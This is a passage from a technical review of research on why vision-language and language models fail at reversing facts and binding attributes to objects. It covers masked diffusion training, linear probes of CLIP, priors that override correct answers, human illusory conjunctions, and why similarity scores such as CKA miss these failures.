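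Kitouni and colleagues had found a hint of more shared structure in models trained with masking at every rate. In a two-dimensional plot, these models' entity representations seemed to follow a regular pattern of shifts, while those from next-word training formed disconnected groups. But the plot showed only entities, so it did not test whether a fact and its reverse share storage.

The masked models learned more than an association between A and B. When Coda-Forno and colleagues swapped the entities but kept the relation, prompting with "B > …", the models never answered A. For example, a model that had learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" did not complete "glon are more dangerous than …" with "femp". In this respect they did better than CLIP, which often treats a caption as equivalent to the same caption with its entities swapped.

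### How masked training helps with reversed questions

Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A when B comes later in the text, but in the question "B is …", B comes earlier. The loss alone doesn't explain why training on one order should help with the other. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* tries to explain this.

In its one-layer model, a visible B at position $j$ adds

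$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of A at the hidden position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ determines how much the model draws on B, and it depends on where the two positions are. The stored weight $Y_{A,B}$ doesn't depend on position. Training on "… is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same weight to answer "B is …", provided that it still attends to B.

For RoPE, a common method of encoding position, the paper proves that attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated under certain assumptions. It also proves that a small training step on the stored weights for B in the forward order lowers the loss in the reverse order. These results don't predict how accurate a trained model will be.

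To test the theory, the researchers trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, then asked for the lowercase letter when the capital came first. On ten-token sequences, the masked diffusion model scored 43.1% on this reversed order and the next-word model scored 0%. Adding a learned vector for each position, which makes the stored evidence depend on position, reduced the masked model's score to 11.5%. ALiBi, which changes attention scores only by an amount that depends on distance, raised it from 43.1% to 99.8%. These three versions of the masked model had the same loss and data but encoded position differently, so the architecture strongly affects how much changing the objective helps.

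BERT also adds a learned vector for each position, yet it scored 86.4% on reversed celebrity facts. However, BERT was trained on other facts in both directions, while the one-layer models were trained without any reversed examples.

Larger models show the same broad difference. After training on facts from the T-REx dataset in one direction only, the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream correctly answered 81.5% and 35.0% of reversed questions, respectively. Three next-word models, including Qwen 3.5, correctly answered at most 2.8%. Dream started as a next-word model, which may be why it did worse than LLaDA.

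He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *DiffER* that masked diffusion doesn't completely remove the failure in language models. They attribute what remains to training that breaks up names, data that favours one direction, and missing relations between entities.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

In one account, masked models store two entries for each fact. In the other, forward training strengthens evidence that reversed questions reuse. The accounts mostly concern different comparisons, so they are more compatible than they sound. In the theory, the one-layer model uses the weight $Y_{A,B}$ to predict A from B, whichever comes first, and a different weight, $Y_{B,A}$, to predict B from A. It therefore also has two entries for each fact, one for each direction of prediction. Masked training can strengthen both, while next-word training on "A is B" strengthens only $Y_{B,A}$.

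Coda-Forno and colleagues compared predicting B from A with predicting A from B, so the theory gives no reason to expect those states to be close. A better test would compare the states for "… > B" and "B < …", which both require the model to predict A from B. If these were also unrelated, that would be evidence against shared storage in larger models.

In the one-layer model, a visible B adds to the score of A whatever the relation is, so it should make A more likely after both "B > …" and "B < …". The masked models in Coda-Forno and colleagues' test never made that mistake. They must combine the entity with the relation in some way that the theory leaves out, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't explain how models learn what an inverse relation means.

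Changing the objective can thus fix a model's answers without producing the single representation of a fact that one might expect. Wang and Sun had already criticised such remedies for avoiding the underlying problem. Their alternative uses the same part of the network to represent an entity whether the model reads it or has to predict it. Trained with a contrastive loss, the model learned to reverse facts, though it did worse as the network got deeper or more names overlapped. It also had to be given the position of each entity in the text in advance.

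Editing a stored fact would test more directly whether a model has one entry or two. Wang and Sun cite earlier work in which editing a fact in a language model failed to update its reverse. If someone edited a masked model so that it completed "A > …" with C instead of B, a model with a single entry should also start to complete "C < …" with A, while a model with two entries would probably still complete "B < …" with A.

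## Information a model holds but does not use

A wrong answer doesn't reveal what information the model had. Suppose a model chooses "a blue car and a red dog" for a picture of a red car and a blue dog. Its mistake could have any of three causes:

- The information is absent from the image vector, so no readout of that vector could reliably give the right answer.
- The information is present, but the readout, here the cosine with the captions, doesn't reach it.
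- The information is present and the readout reaches it, but something else overrides it. A captioner might register that the car is red and still write "blue car" because blue cars are more common in its training text.

Each cause suggests a different remedy. Absent information requires a change to the encoder or its input, information the readout does not reach requires a new readout, and overridden information requires weakening whatever outweighs it. Researchers often infer the cause from the remedy that worked, which is risky because a remedy can also supply information or a skill that the model never had.

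### Colours in CLIP's vectors

Linear probes trained by Koishigarina and colleagues are the main evidence that CLIP's trouble with swap captions comes from its readout. There was one probe for each shape in CLEVR's two-object scenes. The cube probe, for example, received the vector for a scene containing a cube and predicted which of eight colours the cube was. The table gives the probes' average accuracy on object combinations that were not in their training data.

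| Encoder | Image vectors | Text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12% | 12% |
| Trained only to list the colours present | 66% | 85% |
| CLIP | 96% | 100% |
| CLIP, retrained for this task | 99% | 100% |

The second row is a control. Koishigarina and colleagues reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to report which colours a scene contained, without linking colours to objects. A probe given only the set of colours would be right about 56% of the time, because the two objects share a colour in one scene out of eight and the probe would have to guess between two colours in the rest. Both control encoders did better, so they kept some information about which colour belonged to which object, even though their training never required it. For CLIP's 100% on text, 85% is therefore a fairer baseline than 12%.

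A harder test used images crowded with green spheres and red cubes. Half of the images also contained a single red sphere, which adds no new colour or shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture. CLIP performed at chance when choosing between captions, as did a classifier trained on the vectors of an untrained CLIP. In principle, a classifier could detect the red sphere from exact counts of colours and shapes, without information about which colour belongs to which shape, but the counts would have to be accurate to a single object among dozens.

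CLIP's readout does not use this information because the image and text encoders store it differently. A probe's weights indicate which directions in each encoder's vectors carry an object's colour. On CLEVR, the cosine between the image probes' weights and the text probes' weights was 0.20. A match in an object's colour therefore adds little to the score when CLIP takes the inner product of an image vector and a caption vector.

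Koishigarina and colleagues corrected this with a single matrix $A$, which they applied to the text vector before the comparison:

$$s(I,c)=f_{\text{image}}(I)^{\mathsf T}A\,f_{\text{text}}(c)$$

They left both encoders unchanged and trained only $A$, using a contrastive loss with swap captions in the batch. After training, the cosine between the probes' weights was 0.75. The last column of the table shows the results after they or others retrained CLIP's own weights with swap captions. In the last three rows, the retrained model is NegCLIP.

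| Test | CLIP | CLIP with the matrix | CLIP retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 74% | 75% |

The matrix did nearly as well as retraining on every test, with a tiny fraction of the adjustable parameters. It's less clear that the gains on photographs come from binding. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix without swap captions, it scored 64% on ARO's attributes and 59% on its relations, losing nearly all of its gains on that benchmark. The swap captions may have trained it to reject odd wording, as they can with NegCLIP. On CLEVR, where detecting odd wording doesn't help, the matrix did just as well without swap captions. CLEVR's captions share so many words that ordinary batches already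 supply useful comparisons.

### Scenes as sums of objects

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* explains why linear methods work so well on these scenes. It finds that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to the sum of one vector for each object:

$$f(\text{red cube, blue sphere})\approx u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}$$

The study estimated each object's vector by averaging the vectors of all the scenes that contain it. Sums of these estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in CLIP's text vectors and 75% of the variation in its image vectors on PUG:SPARE, compared with 47% for untrained encoders of both kinds. Subtracting one object's vector from a CLEVR scene's vector and adding another's produced a vector whose nearest real scene was essentially always the intended one.

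Adding up vectors for whole objects preserves the pairing of colours with shapes, which is lost when vectors for separate attributes are added up. Attributes alone accounted for most of the variation, up to 84% for text and 71% for images. The pairing information is in the part of $u_{\text{red cube}}$ that the vectors for "red" and "cube" do not account for. After the researchers subtracted the attribute vectors from CLIP's scene vectors, new probes could hardly detect which colours and shapes were present, but they still identified the objects in 99% of captions and 85% of images. This is possible because the subtraction leaves only what is peculiar to each combination, and a linear probe finds little that the remainders for different red objects have in common.

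CLIP doesn't seem to produce these remainders by a general rule. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes containing only objects left out of training. Once training covered over 30% of the possible objects, the predicted vectors had the right attributes more than 80% of the time. But for CLIP's image encoder, they had the right objects at most 20% of the time, regardless of the network's size or the number of objects it had trained on. Two other learning methods gave a similar result. For the dual encoders that learned to bind when trained from scratch, even a small network could predict the vectors of new objects.

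This changes what the earlier probes show. A probe for the colour of cubes needs training scenes with red cubes to learn the answer "red". Koishigarina and colleagues' test scenes must therefore have combined familiar objects in new ways, so the probes did not have to recognise a new object.

The matrix has a similar limitation. CLEVR has only 24 coloured shapes, while the CLIP model in this test has vectors with 768 dimensions. If the text vectors for the 24 objects are linearly independent, some matrix satisfies

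$$A\,u^{\text{text}}_{o}=u^{\text{image}}_{o}\qquad\text{for every object }o$$

Because scenes are nearly sums of objects, the same matrix would also work for every pair of these objects. It could act as a dictionary with one entry per coloured shape, even if the two encoders shared no rule for combining colours with shapes. PUG:SPARE has 96 coloured animals, still far fewer than the vectors' 768 dimensions. Photographs contain many more kinds of object than a vector has dimensions, which may be why the gains were smaller there. Testing the matrix on colour-shape combinations it was not trained on would show whether it is only a dictionary.

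### What a probe can prove

The same study also probed untrained encoders with random weights. A probe passed on a caption or image only if it ranked every object in the scene above every absent object. Probes on CLIP passed on 100% of captions and 96% of images (a supplementary table gives 88% for images), while probes on the untrained encoders passed on 60% of captions and 71% of images.

An untrained network can do well on a binding probe because its random weights scramble the input but preserve much of its information, and a probe trained with labels can undo some of the scrambling. A photograph's pixels also contain everything needed to tell which object is red, so the presence of this information in a network doesn't show that the network learned it. The difference between CLIP's score and that of its untrained counterpart is better evidence of learning than CLIP's score alone.

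Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe what a probe measures in terms of information theory. Let $O$ be the list of which objects are present in a scene, and $Z$ the model's representation of the scene. The binding information in $Z$ is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about $O$:

$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects, and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's average loss is never below $H(O\mid Z)$, and it is higher if the probe is imperfect. Subtracting the loss from $H(O)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the representation. Because a poor probe lowers this bound, a low value doesn't prove that information is missing.

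Huang and colleagues applied this to DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. Each image contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes, and the total uncertainty to resolve was 39.9 bits. The model produces one summary vector for the image and one vector for each patch.

| Probe | Input | Binding information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | summary vector | 14.3% |
| Quadratic | summary vector | 44.9% |
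| Deep network | summary vector | 48.5% |
| Attention with a quadratic readout | patch vectors | 92.2% |

With the linear probe alone, the summary vector would have appeared to hold very little binding information. The deep network extracted more than three times as much, but only slightly more than the quadratic probe, so Huang and colleagues think it recovered most of what was there. If they are right, about half of the binding information never reaches the summary vector, although the patch vectors contain nearly all of it. For a crowded scene, a readout that uses only the summary vector would fail partly because the information is missing.

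CLIP shows signs of the same loss. When Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of CLEVR objects to ten, their text probes stayed above 80% accuracy, but their image probes fell to around 60%. The claim that CLIP's vectors contain the pairings is well supported for two objects but much weaker for ten.

Huang and colleagues also warn that their probes measure information someone could decode, which the model's own readout may be unable to access. To show that a model *uses* some information, researchers have to change that information and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

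### Changing only the inference procedure

Another way to test the readout is to leave CLIP's weights alone and compare images with captions differently. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, did this in four steps:

1. Cut the image into many overlapping crops of different sizes.
2. Split the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as well.
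3. Encode every crop and phrase with the unchanged model, and find the crop with the highest cosine for each phrase.
4. Average these highest cosines to get the score for the image and caption.

They tested the method on computer-generated scenes with swap captions. The table shows group scores, for which chance is 16.7%.

| What the caption swaps | CLIP | CLIP with crops | SigLIP 2 (giant) | SigLIP 2 with crops |
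|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.5% | 76.5% | 6.0% | 96.2% |
| Material | 0.7% | 15.7% | 2.4% | 91.7% |
| Size | 0.2% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Quantity | 3.3% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 19.7% |

Miranda and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is comparing one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. Their results for colour are impressive, but they don't show that the original image vector contained the pairing of colours with objects. The method runs the encoder again on new inputs, many of which contain only one object. If a crop shows just the red car, a model can match it to "red car" without binding, because the colour can belong to only one object. CLIP was already good at scenes with a single object, so the method mostly removes the need for binding.

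An earlier paper on the same method, *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, supports this reading. Splitting only the caption left CLIP's score on colours at about 1%, and adding the crops raised it to 75%. Size remained difficult because enlarging a crop hides how big the object was. The gains were smaller on photographs. On the swap items of BiVLC, a benchmark with both real and generated images, the giant SigLIP 2's group score rose from 7.8% to 29.8%, but CLIP's rose only from 13.7% to 17.0%, which is about chance. On the 171 Winoground items that test composition directly, CLIP did slightly worse.

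Miranda and colleagues' second experiment is more informative about what the encoder computes from the whole image. They trained a small transformer to match CLIP's patch vectors with its word vectors, keeping CLIP fixed and using no crops. After training on COCO photographs, the transformer raised CLIP's average group score on the synthetic scenes from 1.4% to 15.1%, which is still below chance. With Perception Encoder, a newer dual encoder from Meta, the score rose from 8.5% to 30.0%. When the same transformer received one vector for the whole image and one for the whole caption, it scored only 1.2% with CLIP and 1.9% with Perception Encoder. Retraining all of CLIP on COCO left its score at 1.4%.

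This seems to conflict with Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that a single matrix is enough to fix the comparison of whole-image and whole-caption vectors. The training data may explain the difference. They trained and tested the matrix on the same kind of synthetic scene, while Miranda and colleagues trained on photographs and tested on synthetic scenes. If each object has its own entry in a dictionary, one learned from photographs would not include blue metal cubes. Patch vectors apparently make it easier to learn something that transfers. The group score is also a stricter measure than choosing between two captions.

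### Right answers that the prior displaces

Next-word models can fail even when the right answer is already in their output. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 the coded word "jogjefm", in which each letter stands for the one before it in the alphabet. The model decoded all seven letters correctly, one by one (i, n, f, i, d, e, l), but then gave the answer as "infield".

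The readout had access to the right letters here, since they were in the text just before the answer. The model still produced the more probable word, as McCoy and colleagues' account of probability sensitivity predicts. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the correct answers on three tasks, which were counting identical letters, decoding this cipher, and joining the first letters of words. They either added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt or used light fine-tuning on 2,000 to 8,000 examples, with a test set of answers that never appeared in training.

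| Method | Counting | Cipher | First letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Added sentence in the prompt | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence is the most persuasive evidence for the counting and acronym tasks, because it doesn't explain how to do either one. It could have led the model to use a different method, but the model must already have been able to use that method. The sentence barely helped with the cipher, so the argument for that task depends on fine-tuning and on cases like "infidel".

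The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret. Testing on new answers rules out memorisation of the answers, but several thousand examples could still teach the model a better procedure. Zhang and colleagues reply that the same training helped less on two tasks where a prior should matter little: multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. However, multiplication may be harder to learn from a few thousand examples. Their counting results are more convincing. Before fine-tuning, the model did best on multiples of ten and scored 0% on most other numbers. Afterwards, those peaks were gone and accuracy depended on the length of the list, as one would expect if the prior had lost its influence.

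Linear probes gave the opposite result. They did well when the same answers appeared in training and testing, but their accuracy fell to 0% on new answers. If 43 is never the right answer in training, a probe doesn't learn to recognize a list of 43 letters, and it learns to give 43 a low score. The probe's failure is therefore weak evidence about Llama 3, which could give many of the same answers after a change to the prompt or light fine-tuning.

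Zhang and colleagues also looked for the prior inside the model. They first had it guess the answer without seeing the coded word, to find which answers it gave high probability without evidence. They then applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers and compared the answer rankings with those guesses. Most layers' rankings correlated with the prior on either nearly every question or almost none. Even so, two existing methods for adjusting a model along a single direction did not successfully subtract the prior. They scored 3.9% and 6.7% on first letters, worse than the unmodified model, and the better of the two reached only 19.8% on counting.

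### Competence and performance

Whether these models understand what they get wrong depends partly on what "understand" means. Cognitive scientists use a distinction, made famous by the linguist Noam Chomsky, between *competence*, roughly what a system can do in good conditions, and *performance*, what it actually does when other factors interfere. As an extreme example, *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* notes that blocking someone's view does not show that they can't read. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machine learning. A machine's strange errors might reflect a deep difference from human abilities or might be superficial, and anyone comparing the two has to establish which.

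Applied to CLIP and Llama 3, the charitable argument has three premises:

1. A system is competent at a task if it succeeds once someone removes the obstacles.
2. Both models succeed after small changes.
3. Those changes remove obstacles and do not teach the task.

If all three are true, the original errors were failures of performance.

The first premise is reasonable for people, but it requires a definition of "obstacle" that doesn't depend on the outcome. Otherwise any amount of training could count as removing an obstacle. An untrained encoder would then count as competent at binding, since a probe can read the objects from its vectors for 71% of images.

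The second premise is mostly true of CLIP on synthetic scenes and of Llama 3 after fine-tuning. It holds less well for photographs. With prompting alone, Llama 3 still got about half of the answers wrong on questions about counting and first letters.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The sentence in Llama 3's prompt could hardly have taught it to count. But the matrix for CLIP has hundreds of thousands of adjustable parameters and was trained to match images with the right captions, which is the task itself, so it may have learned the task rather than exposed information CLIP already held. One way to tell is to test it on cases unlike those in training. The improvement should extend to those cases if CLIP already held the information, but not if the matrix only learned the training cases.

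The opposing argument is that a system doesn't understand information that never guides its behaviour. To understand that the car is red and the dog is blue, a system has to be able to act on that information, for instance by choosing the right caption over one with the colours swapped. CLIP's vectors contain the information, but its choices between such captions are close to chance. If containing the information were enough for understanding, a photograph would understand the scene too, because its pixels also contain it.

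This argument doesn't work against Llama 3, because the information about the letters clearly affects its answers. It often gets common words right, and even "infield" uses exactly the letters of "infidel". The argument is stronger against CLIP, but it is hard to establish that the information is never used. Other systems use CLIP's image encoder, and they might use information that CLIP's own readout misses. A defender of CLIP can point to these systems, though a critic can answer that the understanding belongs to the larger system. Koishigarina and colleagues note that one such system, LLaVA-1.5, did poorly when other researchers gave it the search task with the red sphere.

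*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* suggests that GPT models may be able to infer what other people think but not do so spontaneously when a situation is uncertain. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* adds that tests can hide abilities by making incidental demands, and cites work by Hu and Frank that found this in language models.

### Human binding errors

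People also attach features to the wrong objects. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention* gives the example of someone who sees a red triangle and a blue square and may then report a blue triangle, an error called an *illusory conjunction*. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. If illusory conjunctions do not show that people fail to understand colour and shape, it seems unfair to conclude from CLIP's errors alone that CLIP does.

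*Demystifying visual awareness* describes a classic 1982 experiment in which Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed participants three coloured letters with a black digit on either side. Participants had to report the digits first, then the position, colour and identity of each letter. They often combined the colour of one letter with the identity of another, even though they were looking straight at the letters.

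Treisman and Schmidt took this as evidence that people need attention to combine features correctly, and that the digits had used it up. The idea comes from Treisman's feature integration theory, in which features remain unbound and interchangeable until a person attends to the object (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019, *The eye that binds*). The theory also fits how people search. *Attention and binding in visual working memory* describes how people quickly find an object with a unique colour or shape, but search slowly, item by item, when only the combination is unique. Damage to parts of the parietal lobes that help to direct attention can also cause binding errors, according to *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*.

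*Demystifying visual awareness* offers a different explanation, that reporting the digits and the letters together is too complex to do all at once. It also warns against making too much of the errors, because the researchers adjusted the display time so that the task was neither so easy that people made no mistakes nor so hard that they guessed.

Both explanations treat the human errors as failures of performance that people can normally correct by looking again. Time pressure also matters. In *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* (Zivony and Eimer, 2024), people often combined features of different items that appeared in rapid succession. CLIP fails without time pressure or a competing task, on a still image with two large objects.

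Miranda and colleagues' crops limit CLIP's processing to one region at a time, roughly as attention is thought to do for people. This resemblance supports the charitable argument only up to a point, because people direct their own attention, while the researchers had to supply the crops, the phrases and the rule for combining them. CLIP can match colours to objects in simple scenes with this procedure but not with its ordinary readout, which also gives it no way to re-examine the scene, as a person can after making an illusory conjunction.

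## What similarity scores register and what they miss

The argument about similarity scores depends on its fourth premise, that the scores do not reflect the differences behind these failures. Two small examples show that a score can be almost or exactly perfect when one model can do a task and the other can't. Whether this happens in trained models has to be tested, and few researchers have measured both similarity and a relevant failure in the same models.

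### A pairing feature that barely lowers the score

Suppose two models represent a scene with the same ten features, which record only the colours and objects it contains. Across the test images, these features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. One model also has an eleventh feature, uncorrelated with the rest, that is positive for a red car with a blue dog and negative for a blue car with a red dog. A linear readout of this model can tell these two scenes apart, but no readout of the other model can, because its ten features have the same values for both.

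Let the eleventh feature have variance $v$. With $n$ test images, the numerator of linear CKA is $10n^2$, and the two norms in the denominator are $n\sqrt{10}$ and $n\sqrt{10+v^2}$. The score is therefore

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10+v^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v^2/10}}$$

| Variance of the pairing feature | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9995 |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 5.5 | 0.50 |

The score weights each feature by the square of its variance, so a feature with a tenth of the variance of the others gets a hundredth of their weight. If the pairing never varies across the test images, for instance because each contains a single object, the feature is constant, so centring removes it and the score is exactly 1.

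By contrast, tripling one of the ten shared features lowers the linear CKA between the old and new versions to 0.60, even though a readout could easily undo the change.

Neighbour overlap can miss the pairing feature too, even when the test set includes every scene's swap. If the feature takes the values $\pm\sqrt{0.1}$, a scene and its swap are 0.63 apart, while two unrelated scenes are typically about 4.5 apart. In the model without the feature, the scene and its swap have the same vector. They are therefore each other's nearest neighbours in both models, unless some other scene is closer than 0.63.

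Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, explain why CKA is insensitive to small distinctions. They prove that it can be written as a sum with one term for every pair of test inputs. Each term measures how similarly the two models represent the difference between those inputs. On captioned COCO photographs, pairs within ten caption neighbours of each other made up 1.7% of all pairs but contributed only 0.26% of the score. A scene and its swap are an extreme case of near neighbours. In a test set of 500 scenes and their 500 swaps, only one pair in 999 consists of a scene and its own swap, and that pair's term is zero if either model gives the scene and its swap the same vector.

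In their main experiment, Weng and colleagues gave every image the caption of a different but similar image. Two annotators judged a sample of the new captions, and both called an estimated 61% of them wrong. CKA between an image model and a text model was still 0.66. When the researchers instead left 80% of the captions in place and shuffled the rest at random, CKA was only 0.46. The mostly wrong captions therefore scored higher than the set that was four-fifths right. These scores come from a nonlinear version of CKA, but the linear version ranked the two sets in the same order.

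They also tested 22 models trained to match images with text. On the pairs that both annotators rejected, the median rate at which the assigned caption or image ranked first fell from 56.0% to 2.5% after the change. Neighbour overlap, with 50 neighbours, fell only from 0.256 to 0.197. Few of these captions would have been swaps, so the experiment doesn't measure binding. But a swap caption is usually even closer to the true one, which should make the swap harder to detect with these scores.

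### Rotating the captions

In the second example, the failure is in how the image and text encoders relate to each other, not in either encoder alone. If we multiply every caption vector in CLIP by −1, the inner product of any two captions stays the same because the minus signs cancel. Linear CKA between the old and new text encoders is therefore exactly 1, and each caption keeps the same neighbours. But every image's score with every caption changes sign, so the caption that used to score highest for an image now scores lowest.

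In CLIP's 512 dimensions, this change is a rotation. Other rotations scramble the scores instead of reversing them. When Weng and colleagues rotated the vectors of one of SigLIP's encoders, the share of correct top matches fell by 47.2 percentage points, as much as when they shuffled the captions. Neighbour overlap between the images and the captions did not change, so using it to compare the two encoders would not have revealed the problem either.

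Two encoders can also work together without being very similar. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, took pairs of COCO items and compared the cosine between the two images with the cosine between their captions. The typical difference was 3.3 times as large for an image model and a text model trained separately as for two text models, and 2.9 times as large for CLIP's two encoders. CLIP can therefore match images with captions even though its encoders' similarity scores differ nearly as much as those of encoders that were never trained together.

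A single matrix repairs CLIP's comparison of image and text vectors on synthetic scenes, which suggests that part of its binding failure lies in that comparison. A similarity score computed only from relationships within each encoder cannot show whether the cosine between image and text vectors depends on which attribute belongs to which object.

A similarity score can also miss a failure when the vectors have not been rotated. The choice of sampler affects whether a masked language model writes mismatched phrases such as "New Angeles", but it does not change the model's vectors for any given input. Comparing the model's vectors before and after a change of sampler would therefore give a similarity score of 1.

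Braun and colleagues showed that two-layer linear networks can produce the same outputs with very different hidden representations. They derived formulas for all the weights that fit a given set of training data as well as possible. In most of these solutions, the data place almost no constraint on the hidden vectors. For a network that places items in a hierarchy, they could choose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs.

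This freedom disappears in the solutions with the smallest weights. For a given task, these solutions all have the same table of inner products between hidden vectors, so linear CKA between any two of them is 1. Common training methods penalise large weights, so real networks may be closer to this case than to the elephant example. But the table depends only on which input directions matter and how much, not on which outputs they lead to, so two small-weight networks trained on different tasks could have a linear CKA of 1 and still produce different outputs.

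### What the scores show about trained models

Similarity scores partly reflect training objectives. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues computed linear CKA between each pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets and tested whether the pairs most similar on one dataset were also the most similar on another. The ranking of pairs mostly stayed the same across datasets, with an average correlation of 0.756.

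How well the similarity ranking carried over from one set of images to another depended more on the models' training objectives than on their architecture or size. The ranking was most consistent among models trained on images without labels or captions, and least consistent between image classifiers and image-text models, which is the comparison that matters here. For that comparison, similarity on ordinary photographs may therefore be a poor guide to similarity on other inputs, such as swapped scenes.

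Whether two models appear similar can also depend on which layers are compared. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. In each model, they located the first layer at which a linear probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. They called the layers up to that point "pre-decision". Across 91 pairs of models, linear CKA averaged 0.875 in the pre-decision layers and 0.274 in the later ones.

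These figures don't measure the effect of different objectives, because all the models began as next-word predictors. High similarity before the decision isn't clearly a result of training either. In a separate comparison, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Part of the reason may be that CKA is inflated in wide networks, as Gröger and colleagues describe. On 800 inputs, two models whose vectors consisted of 4,096 unrelated random numbers would score about 0.84. Real vectors vary mainly in far fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller for them.

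Width alone can't explain the drop in similarity after the decision, because each model's vectors are equally wide at every layer. But the last layers prepare for the output, and the models have different vocabularies, so some of the divergence could reflect how they divide text into tokens. Similarity in the middle layers was also a poor predictor of behaviour. CKA between pairs of models was higher on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

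In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compare training objectives using three models: LLaDA, trained from scratch with masked diffusion; Qwen2.5, trained to predict the next word; and Dream, which began as Qwen2.5 and was then trained with diffusion. For each model, they measured the cosine between a token's vector at one layer and at the next. They did not use CKA because it compares whole sets of inputs and they wanted a value for each token.

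In LLaDA, the vectors hardly changed over the first 13 layers, with cosine similarities above 0.95. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. Skipping layers therefore hurt LLaDA less. It kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems when Goel and colleagues skipped six layers, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% when they skipped four. They attribute the difference to the training objective, although the models also differ in their training data. LLaDA was the only large diffusion model trained from scratch that they could use.

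Dream's pattern across layers closely followed that of Qwen2.5, even though its later training objective was like LLaDA's. This would suggest that Dream was still a next-word model. But in the reversal tests described earlier, Dream did far better than the next-word models, though not as well as LLaDA, which suggests that diffusion training had changed it considerably. The two results come from different studies, and two models can have the same pattern across layers while representing inputs quite differently, so this is only a hint that such measures can miss a change of objective.

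### Similarity and binding in the same models

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tests the fourth premise most directly. Chung and Kim tested 26 image encoders, including versions of CLIP, image classifiers, and models trained to fill in hidden patches. They gave each encoder a query image of simple shapes and a set of options. The correct option had the same shapes in the same places but in completely different colours, and the wrong options had the same shapes in different places. They took the option whose vector had the highest cosine with the query's as the encoder's answer. Accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 44.6%, and chance was 25%.

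Chung and Kim then gave all the encoders 200 of these images and computed linear CKA for every pair. If the score registered binding, pairs with less similar representations should have had larger gaps in accuracy. The correlation was 0.014, essentially zero. Procrustes distance is roughly how far apart two sets of vectors remain after the best possible rotation, and its correlation was 0.144, which is also consistent with chance ($p=0.125$).

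The similarity scores were computed on the binding images themselves, so the result can't be due to test inputs that never varied the arrangement, but it has other limitations. Of the 26 encoders, 21 scored below chance, so something about the wrong options seems to have made the encoders favour them. Their accuracy may therefore reflect what the cosine responds to as much as what the vectors contain. Most encoders also scored between 12% and 24%, so a similarity score had only small differences to predict. The task also involves shapes and positions, while swap captions usually involve colours and objects.

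A different measurement did predict accuracy. Chung and Kim calculated how an encoder's vector responds to small changes in the pixels, then estimated how many independent directions that response covers. If $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$ are the strengths of the response in $m$ directions, the estimate is

$$\frac{(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

This measure equals $m$ if all the strengths are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.69. The two most accurate encoders, Barlow Twins and VICReg, have losses that explicitly discourage redundant features, and Chung and Kim argue that such losses preserve a wide range of responses. But the top three encoders were also the only three that used the ResNet-50 architecture, so the evidence doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture.

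They also found a correlation of 0.69 between this measurement and SugarCrepe scores across 13 versions of CLIP. This is only weak evidence about binding, because few SugarCrepe items are swaps.

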